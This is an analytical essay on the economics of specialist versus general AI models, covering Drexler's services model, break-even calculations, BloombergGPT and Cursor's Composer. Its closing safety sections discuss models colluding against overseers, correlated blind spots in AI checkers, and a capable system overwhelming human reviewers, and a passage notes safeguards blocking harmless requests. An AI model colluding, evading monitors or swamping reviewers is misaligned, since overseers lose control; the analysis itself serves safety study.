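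## When a specialist model is worth building

A firm with a lot of work of one kind can train its own model for that work instead of paying to use a general model. Whether this pays depends on how much the specialist costs to build, how much it saves on each request, and how soon a general model becomes as cheap or as good. These factors could keep specialists out of most router pools even if specialist training does improve a model.

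### One shared model for many tasks

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett objected that Drexler's prediction had left out foundation models. A developer trains a foundation model, which is large, once on broad data and then adapts it to many tasks, usually by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of the task. Drexler was writing only months after fine-tuning became popular for language models. Barnett thought Drexler expected developers to train a separate model from scratch for every task, with as little computing as the task allowed, though he granted that Drexler may not have meant this.

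Barnett uses invented figures to show the waste in training a separate model for each task. In the example, training a model from scratch for any one task, such as translating, driving or stacking boxes, costs $1 trillion. A developer could instead spend $999 billion on a general model and another $1 billion adapting it to each task.

| Number of tasks | Separate models | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
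| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

How much this saves depends on how much of the cost the tasks can share. If *s* is the shared fraction and *N* is the number of tasks, the shared model saves this fraction of the total:

$$s\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

In Barnett's example, the tasks can share 99.9% of the cost (*s* = 0.999), so the saving on 100 tasks is 98.9%. If they could share only a tenth of the cost, the saving would be 9.9%, and separate models would be only slightly worse.

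Drexler expected specialties to share little, because a chemist's knowledge hardly depends on a financial manager's. But both also read, write, calculate and follow instructions. If those shared abilities account for most of the training cost, Barnett's argument works even if the specialized knowledge is as separate as Drexler thought.

Barnett concluded that only a few firms would be able to afford the best foundation models, and that most important AI systems would be modified versions of a few base models. A flaw in one base model could then spread to products throughout the economy. He thought this meant CAIS needed an update, not that it was refuted. Drexler defined a service by what it delivers, so a thousand fine-tuned versions of one model could still count as a thousand services.

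He also suggested that some specialization could remain because a general model costs more to run than a narrow one. After fine-tuning a model for translation, a company would want to compress it into a smaller version that still translates well enough. But running a company may require such broad ability that compressing the model would do more harm than good.

A small model trained narrowly for translation is mostly a price tier, because at equal prices a buyer would choose the full model unless the training had also made the small one better at translation. If Barnett is right, there could be many specialized models but very few task specialties.

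### How lumpy AI might be

When Drexler's report came out in 2019, the economist Robin Hanson distinguished lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. Innovation is lumpy when a few big advances provide most of the progress, so one team could suddenly pull far ahead. Tasks are lumpy when one system can do a wide range of them much more efficiently than several separate systems could.

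Hanson had long argued that innovation is rarely lumpy enough for one small AI project to take over the world. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also thought AI was unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive with little warning. He read Drexler as making a similar argument about tasks.

Several of the critics he quotes expected single systems to handle large groups of tasks. Rohin Shah thought deep learning had shown that a system trained as a whole works better than one assembled from designed parts. Another argued that combining services would be more efficient if many of them need similar abilities. Barnett made a similar objection four years later.

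Hanson's reply drew on research into why firms make some things and buy others. A firm tends to make what it has to coordinate closely with its main decisions, or what it can't easily specify in a contract. Without reasons like these, he said, smaller units are usually more efficient. He compared the fear of one giant AI to Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end with a few giant firms.

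Barnett thought foundation models counted against Hanson's view. He argued that once somebody had spent the $999 billion, automation could spread to almost every task very quickly, which would be one big lump of innovation. But he also accepted that generality grows gradually, with GPT-3 more general than GPT-2 and GPT-4 more general still.

A single general model can therefore handle many different tasks even if no company has made a huge advance that others can't match. Evidence from the market for models fits this fairly well. One general model does law, code and translation, yet the leading maker on OpenRouter changed more than once in 2025, which would be surprising if one company had made such an advance.

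### The break-even point

A firm deciding whether to build a specialist can start with a simple calculation. Let *F* be the cost of building it, and let $c_g$ and $c_s$ be the costs of one call to the general model and to the specialist. The specialist pays for itself after this many calls:

$$N^*=\frac{F}{c_g-c_s}$$

In this invented example, a firm can build a specialist model for $500,000 and run it for 0.4 cents a call, while a general model costs 2 cents a call. Each call to the specialist saves 1.6 cents, so the firm breaks even after 31.25 million calls. At 2 million calls a month, that takes almost 16 months.

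If the general model's price halves to 1 cent, each call saves only 0.6 cents and the break-even point rises to 83.3 million calls, or about three and a half years. If it halves again, each call saves 0.1 cents and the firm needs 500 million calls. Cutting the general model's price by three-quarters multiplies the number of calls needed by sixteen, because the firm earns back its investment from the difference between the two prices.

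The specialist may also get cheaper to run, for instance if everyone gets access to better processors. If the cost per call halves for both models, the specialist saves 0.8 cents per call and breaks even at 62.5 million calls. A price cut from cheaper computing therefore weakens the case for a specialist less than one from a better general model or a smaller profit margin.

Demirer and colleagues estimated that the lowest price for GPT-4-class capability halved every two and a half months. At that rate, the general model in this example would cost less than the specialist within six months. The firm would have recovered only about $69,000 of its $500,000 by then, assuming the specialist's costs stayed the same. This is close to the worst case because it assumes the buyer always switches to the cheapest model that meets a fixed standard. A firm that needs the newest flagship would see prices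 fall much more slowly.

The next general model may also be more accurate. Suppose a wrong answer costs the firm *L*, and the models are right with probabilities $a_g$ and $a_s$. The saving per call then becomes:

$$\big[c_g+(1-a_g)L\big]-\big[c_s+(1-a_s)L\big]$$

If the specialist still costs 0.4 cents a call and is right 95% of the time, the break-even points are as follows.

| General model | If a mistake costs 10 cents | If a mistake costs 50 cents |
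|---|---|---|
| 2 cents a call, 93% right | 27.8 million calls | 19.2 million calls |
| 1 cent a call, 93% right | 62.5 million calls | 31.3 million calls |
| 1 cent a call, 97% right | 125 million calls | Never |

When mistakes are expensive, a specialist model is a better investment as long as it is more accurate than the general model, but it becomes worthless sooner once the general model overtakes it. In the bottom right cell, the firm would lose money by using the specialist even though it still costs less than half as much per call. For work such as law and medicine, where mistakes do the most harm, a specialist is therefore worth building only if its accuracy lead lasts.

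### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

BloombergGPT is the best-known case of a specialist model that a general model overtook. The financial data company Bloomberg announced it in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) argued in *BloombergGPT* that general models could not replace models built for a domain. Most of Bloomberg's uses were in finance, and the company had been collecting financial documents for decades.

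"BloombergGPT: A Large Language Model for Finance" describes a model with 50.6 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 569 billion tokens. About half the training data was financial, including company filings, news and selected web pages, and the rest was public text. Training took about 53 days on 512 GPUs, or roughly 650,000 GPU-hours. The computing budget was twice that, to leave room for failures and restarts.

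On financial tasks, BloombergGPT clearly beat the three open general models that Wu and colleagues compared it with, but all three were much weaker than GPT-4. Later in 2023, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, by Li, Chan and colleagues, compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT and with small models trained for single tasks. Five tasks had scores for all three:

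| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is positive | 86.0 | 51.0 | 84.0 |
| Judging opinions in news and short posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Answering a series of questions about company accounts | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

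The last row gives accuracy. The others give F1, a score out of 100 that counts both missed items and false ones.

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may be the reason. They took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper instead of running the model, so differences in prompts could explain part of the gap, though probably not a gap of 33 points on the questions about accounts.

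BloombergGPT's one win, on finding names, is also doubtful evidence that financial training helped. GPT-NeoX, a general model less than half BloombergGPT's size, scored slightly higher on the same task, at 61.0.

The small models did much better against GPT-4, leading by 9 points on headlines and 26 on names. Another small model led by 9 points on identifying how companies and people in a filing are related. If a firm had used the small models on these three datasets and GPT-4 on the study's other five, its average score would have been about 5.6 points higher than with GPT-4 alone. That average mixes two kinds of score, so it is only a rough estimate of the domain gain. The comparison ignores price, so the small models' leads reflect real task specialties.

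Those specialties were very narrow. The model that scored 82.7 at finding names was trained on documents similar to those in the test. The same kind of model scored only 17.2 when trained on a general dataset. These results also date from 2023, and later general models may have caught up with the small ones too.

Bloomberg spent heavily on BloombergGPT, a model for everything in finance, and the model lost most of its advantage within months. A small model for one kind of headline costs little to train, so by the break-even formula it doesn't need many calls or years of use to be worth building.

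General models may be absorbing some coding specialists in the same way. By June 2026, GitHub's examples of models in Copilot's pool no longer included any coding specialists. A change of examples is weak evidence, and at least one company was investing in specialist coding models at the time.

### A coding model for one product

Cursor, the coding tool whose router reserves frontier models for harder work, also trains its own model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company made it.

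1. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open general model with 1.04 trillion parameters. It is a mixture of experts that uses 32 billion of them at a time.
2. It continued the model's original training on data that consisted mostly of code.
3. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries coding tasks and the training process favors the attempts that work. The tasks ran in a copy of Cursor's own software, with the same tools that the finished model would use.

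Cursor took the general part of its model from outside the company and made the part that has to fit closely with its product. The project illustrates both Barnett's shared ancestor and Hanson's choice between making and buying.

According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger said that training exclusively on code had allowed a smaller and cheaper model. "It won't help you do your taxes," he added. This can only describe Cursor's own training, because the model was built on Kimi K2.5, which had already been trained on much else. With a trillion parameters, it is also far larger than Barnett's compressed translator.

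The extra training seems to have taught Cursor's model to solve new problems. Cursor found that the model's average score rose throughout training, as did the share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts. Researchers have suspected that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at problems it could already solve occasionally, but that should raise only the average score. Cursor measured this on its own tasks, though, and did not give any rival model the same training.

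Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' real work. A typical CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten in two widely used public tests, and has a much shorter problem description. These tasks may well be more realistic, but a model trained in Cursor's software has an advantage on a test Cursor designed, so the score is a better guide for Cursor's customers than for anyone else.

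According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the next version, Composer 2.5, ranked third on Artificial Analysis's independent index of coding agents and first on a set of hard software problems. It also came second in both time and cost per task. It costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and its output price is one-sixth of GPT-5.4's.

If every model cost the same, a buyer would probably choose one of the two models ranked above Composer for most coding, but might still choose Composer for the hard problems. Composer therefore appeals mostly as a cheap tier for code, with some evidence of a task specialty. The rankings also cover whole agents, so Cursor's software may explain some of Composer's results.

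Composer also reduces a customer's need for a tiered router that separates easy requests from hard ones. During training, Cursor penalized long attempts, and the penalty for each extra step was larger on a short task than on a long one. The model learned to finish easy requests quickly and to spend more effort on hard ones.

The cost of adapting the base model fits Barnett's argument less well. Cursor says that its own additional training accounted for 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5. That would be almost six times as much as the training of Kimi K2.5, whereas in Barnett's example adapting the model costs a thousandth as much as building it. The figure comes from Cursor's own publicity and counts only computing, so it leaves out the salaries and failed experiments behind Kimi. Even so, making a specialist that can compete with flagships was evidently not cheap.

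Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. If that model is good only at code, it will count against Barnett's prediction that nearly everyone would build on a few shared bases, whereas a general model would be another shared base.

Router pools are poor evidence about specialist models like Cursor's Composer 2. When it launched, VentureBeat found no indication that Cursor would offer it outside its own product. A company that trains a model to gain an advantage over rivals has little reason to sell it to them, so other companies' routers can't include it, however good it is.

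### Small models inside agents

Specialist models might also survive in agents. An agent on a long job calls a model many times, mostly for small, repetitive tasks such as filling in a form or choosing the next tool. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that small models should handle most of these calls. It defines a small model as one that runs fast enough on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about ten billion parameters.

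"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" says that serving a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and computation as serving one with seven billion, and that the smaller model can be fine-tuned in a few hours of GPU time. The paper also argues that an agent's instructions already confine a large model to a small part of what it can do, so the firm pays for abilities it has deliberately chosen not to use. A small model trained on only one output format may even be more reliable, which matters because other software has to read the output.

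Belcak and colleagues propose that firms replace large models in stages.

1. The firm records the agent's calls to its large model and removes private information.
2. Once it has 10,000 to 100,000 examples, it groups similar calls to find tasks that keep coming up.
3. It picks a small model for each such task and fine-tunes it on the recorded examples. The small model can also learn by imitating the large model's answers.
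4. It retrains the small models and the router from time to time as the work changes.

If many firms did this, the result would look much like Drexler's collection of services, except that a general model would have produced the training data for the specialist models that replaced it.

Estimates of how much work could move to small models rest on judgment so far. Belcak and colleagues estimated that specialists could reliably take over 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle, all open-source agents. They did not test these estimates by replacing any calls. If every call in MetaGPT cost the same, moving 60% of them to a model ten times cheaper would cut the bill by 54%. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the calls a small model can handle are likely to be the short ones, which cost less to begin with.

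They also consider the objection that a large model may understand language better even on narrow tasks. They answer that fine-tuning can make up the difference, and that agents divide problems into steps too simple for a broad understanding to matter much. They describe the economics of running many small models as unresolved.

A specialist model's servers are harder to keep busy. A provider of one general model can fill quiet periods with other customers' requests, but servers running a model for insurance forms sit idle when no forms arrive. In the invented example, the specialist's cost of 0.4 cents a call assumed busy servers. If they were busy only a quarter of the time and cost the same to run, each call would cost 1.6 cents. The break-even point would rise from 31.25 million calls to 125 million, and once the general model's price fell to 1 cent, the specialist would lose money on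 every call.

A firm can also use one of the small general models that flagship makers sell, which need no fine-tuning. In the Switchcraft tests, GPT-5-nano came within about three points of the best model at a fraction of the cost. A specialist should be compared with that kind of model, which offers most of the tenfold or thirtyfold saving without the firm having to build anything. A specialist may still be worth building if the last three points matter or if the firm's data can't leave its own computers.

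Belcak and colleagues argue that few agents use small specialist models because investment has gone heavily into central computing for large models, benchmarks reward generality, and small models get little publicity. The cost of building a specialist explains it at least as well. A firm making a few million calls a year would never recover that cost, while a very large user might recover it within weeks.

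### Same model, different permissions

Some models that look like specialists differ only in their safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have different names and customers, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says they share "identical model weights". Fable is available to everyone and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted.

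Mythos and Fable have the same knowledge, but a benchmark could easily make them look like models with different specialties. Suppose, with invented figures, that the underlying model can answer 90% of a set of biology questions and Fable's safeguards block 30% of the questions at random. Mythos would score 90% and Fable 63%. A rival general model that answers 75% and blocks nothing would beat Fable by 12 points, and a calculation of the domain gain would count those points as the rival's specialty in biology.

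Something similar may happen among Anthropic's models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests. But Fable 5.1's safeguards are more likely to activate than Opus 5's, and they block some harmless requests as a precaution. A security team without special access might therefore get more help from Opus 5, the less capable model.

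The safeguards can also act as a router. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the earlier Fable 5 automatically passed riskier requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus received these requests because it was less capable of fulfilling them, but someone who saw only the traffic might mistake it for a specialist in those subjects.

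A product named for a domain doesn't necessarily run on a specialist model. Claude Security, which scans a company's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs, runs on Mythos 5.1. Customers are buying a specialized service, but Mythos 5.1 is the same model that answers general questions under the name Fable.

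## Specialized services that a router does not show

A router can choose only among models that could each answer the same request, so the models must accept the same kind of input and return the same kind of output. This requirement excludes many specialist models before anyone measures whether they perform better in their domain. For example, if a system uses a speech recognizer alongside its language models, the language-model router's records don't show it.

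### Specialists outside the pool

Suppose a customer phones an insurance company about a claim. A speech recognizer turns the call into text, and a document reader extracts the figures from a scanned form. A router picks a small general model from a pool of eight to write the reply, and a speech synthesizer reads it aloud. The router's log records only the choice among general models, although the system also used three specialist models.

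Other specialized services enter a system as tools. A developer can give a language model a list of functions, and the model picks one and supplies its inputs. Web search and image generation can work this way. So can protein-structure prediction, in which a model takes a protein's sequence of building blocks and returns its likely shape.

In Microsoft's Switchcraft, the router chooses only the model, and that model decides which tool to call. Even if one tool were a protein-structure predictor, a list of the router's choices would contain only general models.

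The absence of such specialists from routers' pools is therefore very weak evidence against Drexler. But this bias mostly concerns speech, images and other data that a text model doesn't handle. A legal or medical language model could be part of an ordinary pool, so the small domain gains measured between text subjects still count as evidence.

Some tools don't support Drexler's prediction either. A theorem checker such as Lean, which Epoch AI used in its test on the Erdős problems, is ordinary software. People use it because it checks each step of a proof by fixed rules rather than by estimating whether the step is correct. Its usefulness is therefore not evidence that specialized AI models can compete with general ones.

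Some specialist tools may also be temporary. When Drexler wrote, separate networks handled translation, which general models now do routinely. Testing whether a speech recognizer has a real task specialty would require comparing its results with those of a general model that accepts audio and runs at the same cost. Protein-structure predictors are probably less likely to be replaced, because their inputs and outputs have little in common with conversation.

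### Counting the parts of an agent system

Cursor has described its coding agent, as it worked in the summer of 2026, in enough detail for a rough count of its parts.

| Component | What it does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Compass | Scores the complexity of each turn | Specialist model |
| Classifier | Labels the domain and type of task | Specialist model or fixed rules |
| Budget control | Keeps the average cost within a limit | Ordinary software |
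| Grok | Handles simple turns | General model |
| Sol, Opus and Fable | Handle harder turns | General models |
| Coding tools | Let the chosen model work on the code | Ordinary software |

This makes four general models, one or two specialist models, and at least two pieces of ordinary software. Compass is a specialist in a strict sense because it only predicts whether a turn needs a stronger model. It isn't listed in the pool because it helps choose from it. The same is true of GitHub's HyDRA and the small language model inside Switchcraft.

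Drexler expected some services to do nothing except coordinate other services, so a trained router is a minor example of what he predicted. Counting components gives Compass the same weight as Fable, but general models almost certainly account for nearly all the spending.

Perplexity's Computer has a different mix, with two specialists among its six named models, though the proportion may not hold for its other models. Perplexity needs those two because its product makes images and video as well as text, whereas Cursor's product works on code. The share of specialists in a system therefore depends partly on how many kinds of output it covers.

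### One model, many services

Even a complete count of models wouldn't settle whether Drexler was right, because he defined a service by what it delivers. By this definition, a general model that translates contracts under one set of instructions and reviews code under another provides two services. Drexler took this approach from software engineering, where designers specify what a component should do separately from how it does it.

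Drexler's main example of a bounded service is machine translation. A good translator needs to know about sports, technical subjects and human motives, but its job is narrow because it only turns text in one language into text in another. He concluded that a system can have very broad knowledge and still do a limited task.

One of the systems he cites already had some of the advantages of a general model. Google had trained a single network with 278 million parameters to translate twelve language pairs. Its model for one pair was the same size, so twelve separate models would have had about 3.3 billion parameters in total. The shared network translated slightly less well than the best single-pair models but came reasonably close.

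Drexler also expected the boundaries between specialties to be soft. He thought a component that translates chemistry textbooks would benefit from models trained on mathematics. This position is milder than his argument that fields such as chemistry and financial management hardly depend on one another.

His report makes one definite claim about how services would work internally. He expected translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and computer security to be services that "will or readily could be" built as "substantially distinct computational systems". The weaker claim, that they readily could be, stays true even if nobody builds separate systems. The stronger claim, that they will be, has held up poorly, since Claude Mythos 5.1 finds security flaws using the same weights that are used to answer general questions under the name Fable.

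Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after GPT-4 came out. He had pictured specialized systems providing specialized services, but he acknowledged that a single language model could now translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that combining broad abilities in one system would make it too complex, and he accepted that language models had weakened this argument considerably, though not decisively. General agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still saw no good reason to prefer them, but he thought people would probably build them.

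He still thought the model as a whole fitted the facts well. Developers were adapting general AI models to particular tasks with extra training and written instructions, which made the AI models cheaper, more reliable and better at those tasks. In his view, general ability makes it easier to specialize. This moves specialization from building an AI model to adapting it later, which may take only a page of instructions.

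In 2023, he included FrugalGPT, a cascade that starts with cheap models and ends with GPT-4, among his examples of modular systems, so he was already counting price tiers as support for his view. He also thought it very likely that the best general language systems would use several models even for language tasks. ChatGPT did so in 2025, but its router chose between faster and slower general models from one company, so his forecast came true there without any specialized models.

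### Whether the services model rules anything out

If a cascade, a pool of specialists and one general model with many sets of instructions all fit CAIS, it is hard to say what wouldn't. Drexler called the services model "extraordinarily flexible". He also intended it partly as advice, since he thought building AI as separate services would be safer, and that advice could be right even if companies ignore it.

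Some early readers thought CAIS ruled out certain outcomes. In a 2019 discussion on LessWrong, Wei Dai argued that a general-purpose AI could replace many narrow services, so the world would already have moved past CAIS by the time such an AI existed. Rohin Shah, who had written the summary under discussion, replied that CAIS emphasizes progress on tasks in particular domains rather than the arrival of a general-purpose reasoner. On either account, the general models now on sale are strong evidence against Drexler's view.

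The dispute returned in the comments on Barnett's 2023 post, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*. Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. A commenter objected that copies of ChatGPT are not millions of AIs in any sense that matters, because they have the same memories and mostly the same values. The commenter accused Barnett of a motte-and-bailey (making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged). Barnett agreed that identical copies count against Drexler's model, but he pointed out that GPT-4 provided a bounded service and didn't make long-term plans with other copies of itself.

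The same commenter said that millions of different fine-tuned versions of the largest models, owned by different companies, would look somewhat like Drexler's forecast. In 2023, the commenter saw no sign of this except among smaller models such as Llama and Falcon.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one.

| Claim | Evidence against it | Can routing data test it? |
|---|---|---|
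| There will be many narrow models | General models match specialists at equal prices | Yes, for tasks that the pool covers |
| AI will work in many bounded roles | Most work goes to agents with open-ended tasks and broad access | Only slightly |
| No single unified agent will dominate | Many copies of a model pursue one long-term goal together | No |

Each claim can be true without the others. A company could combine many narrow models into one agent with a single goal, or use one general model for thousands of unrelated jobs. Evidence that models are specialized or general therefore doesn't show whether AI will stay divided into separate services or become a unified agent.

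A router's log records which model answered a request. To test the claim about bounded roles, an auditor would also need the model's instructions, permissions and time limit. *Delegated agents in practice* describes one way the roles could become less bounded. As a company adapts a service to one user's needs, the service becomes more like an agent acting for that user. This could happen without any change to the router's pool of models.

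Routing data are even less useful for evaluating the claim about a unified agent, because a router handles two requests to the same model the same way whether they come from unrelated users or from two steps of one long plan.

The objection that CAIS is compatible with any outcome therefore applies to its loosest version, in which any useful AI system counts as a collection of services. It doesn't apply to the version that predicted separate systems for separate kinds of work, because general models have largely contradicted that prediction. Drexler's supporters can fairly reply that he defined services by function from the start. But if a service's internal workings don't matter, a router's pool full of specialized models wouldn't confirm his view either.

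### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind present the services view as a warning in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task humans routinely do, may first appear as a network of agents. No single agent would be generally intelligent, but each could pass tasks to others with better skills or tools. They call this a "patchwork AGI" and cite Drexler's model as a precedent.

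Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. They expect this demand to produce many specialized agents, along with routers to direct work among them. But the cheaper model may simply be a lower price tier rather than a specialized one. They also say that custom models might remain slightly cheaper even if frontier models became much cheaper. By the break-even formula, a firm that saves only slightly on each call needs a very large number of calls to recover what it spent on a custom model.

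They also describe a kind of specialization that doesn't need specialist models. Developers surround a model with software, known as scaffolding, that controls its steps and gives it tools. Scaffolding designed for one field can make an agent better there and worse elsewhere, so two agents built on the same model may have complementary skills.

In an invented example from the paper, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One plans the work and writes the final summary, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyze trends.

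Four copies of one general model could fill all these roles, each with a different tool. A single copy with all the tools might also handle the whole report. In that case, any benefit from using a group depends on practical limits, such as how much text one model can take in at once, or on rules that stop any one agent from having every permission.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects. A fair test would compare the network with its best member, giving that member the same tools and budget, much as the domain gain compares a pool with its best single model. If the best member did equally well, the network wouldn't be the source of the general ability. The patchwork hypothesis is therefore easier to test than the loosest version of CAIS.

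Some of the case for a patchwork has already weakened, because agents that can do longer tasks alone have less need of other agents. Tomašev and colleagues note that single agents couldn't yet complete long tasks, and that most models managed only software work of less than three hours. This figure is a time horizon, meaning that a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more.

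They also worry that a better method of dividing up tasks could suddenly turn an ordinary network into a patchwork AGI, possibly before anybody noticed. Tests of routers show no sign of such a jump, since the best of the 21 methods in *The Routing Plateau* had almost the same accuracy. But those routers only picked a model for each question. A system that also breaks up a job and combines the results could improve much more, so this result is only mildly reassuring.

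### What general models change about safety

If specialist models handled most tasks, their limited knowledge would provide some protection against misuse. A model with knowledge of only insurance forms couldn't help anyone write malware. Drexler thought that dividing work among components with restricted abilities could help make AI safe, though he didn't think this approach suited every task.

Price tiers don't offer this protection. A cheaper general model is usually weaker than a flagship in all subjects, but it isn't missing any particular one. A model that a hospital uses for appointments can also answer some questions about chemistry and programming. It may be too weak to do serious harm, but that safeguard disappears as cheap models improve.

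Limits on task, time and access can still work with general models, and Anthropic already uses some of them to separate Fable from Mythos. Tomašev and colleagues propose that every agent register a role, such as data analyst, and receive access only to the functions and database tables that the role requires. They would also place barriers between groups of agents, so an agent that runs code could contact one with access to data only through a monitored gateway.

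These limits are less robust than a lack of knowledge. If a barrier fails, everything the general model can do becomes available, while a model that never learned chemistry remains useless for chemistry wherever it ends up. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that people approve important actions, but they warn that a very capable system could send reviewers more requests than they can handle.

A bounded task doesn't guarantee a harmless answer either. In the LessWrong discussion, Dai imagined asking a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service would stop once it had delivered the plan, but the plan might involve deceiving or killing people. Shah replied that the dangerous goals would belong to the plan and not to the service. He thought such problems would be easier to find and fix, though he admitted he couldn't really explain why. His reply is most convincing when a person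 reads the plan before anyone acts on it. Dai was worried about a developer who removes that step to save time.

Safety also depends on how many different models do the work. Suppose one model acts and two others check it, and each checker misses a fraction *p* of harmful actions. If ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both miss the same harmful action is:

$$P(\text{both miss})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

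If two checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, that rises to 5.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, it is 10%, so the second checker adds nothing. Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of defense, which they say works if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. Copies of one model, or versions adapted from a common ancestor, are less likely to meet that condition.

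Similar models might also find it easier to cooperate against their overseers. Drexler writes that collusion is easier among a few participants who share histories and objectives, deal with each other repeatedly, and can see what the others do. He recommends using many diverse systems, with some proposing answers and others criticizing them. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies of one base model may coordinate better because their goals conflict less. This helps when the group is doing what its owner wants, but it is dangerous if the shared goals are bad.

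A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* recommended having a model's work checked by a model from a completely different lineage. In 2023, that meant using Google's PaLM 2 to check GPT-4 and vice versa.

A router's pool shows how many developers its operator depends on. Amazon's Bedrock router chooses between two models from one family. Microsoft's pool is much more varied, but 34 of its 43 models come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Either router could save money while offering less independent checking than its number of models suggests.

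Company names aren't a reliable guide to lineage, however. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from another developer. A customer who asked Kimi to check Composer's code would be using products from two companies, but the checker would be the model that Composer was built on.
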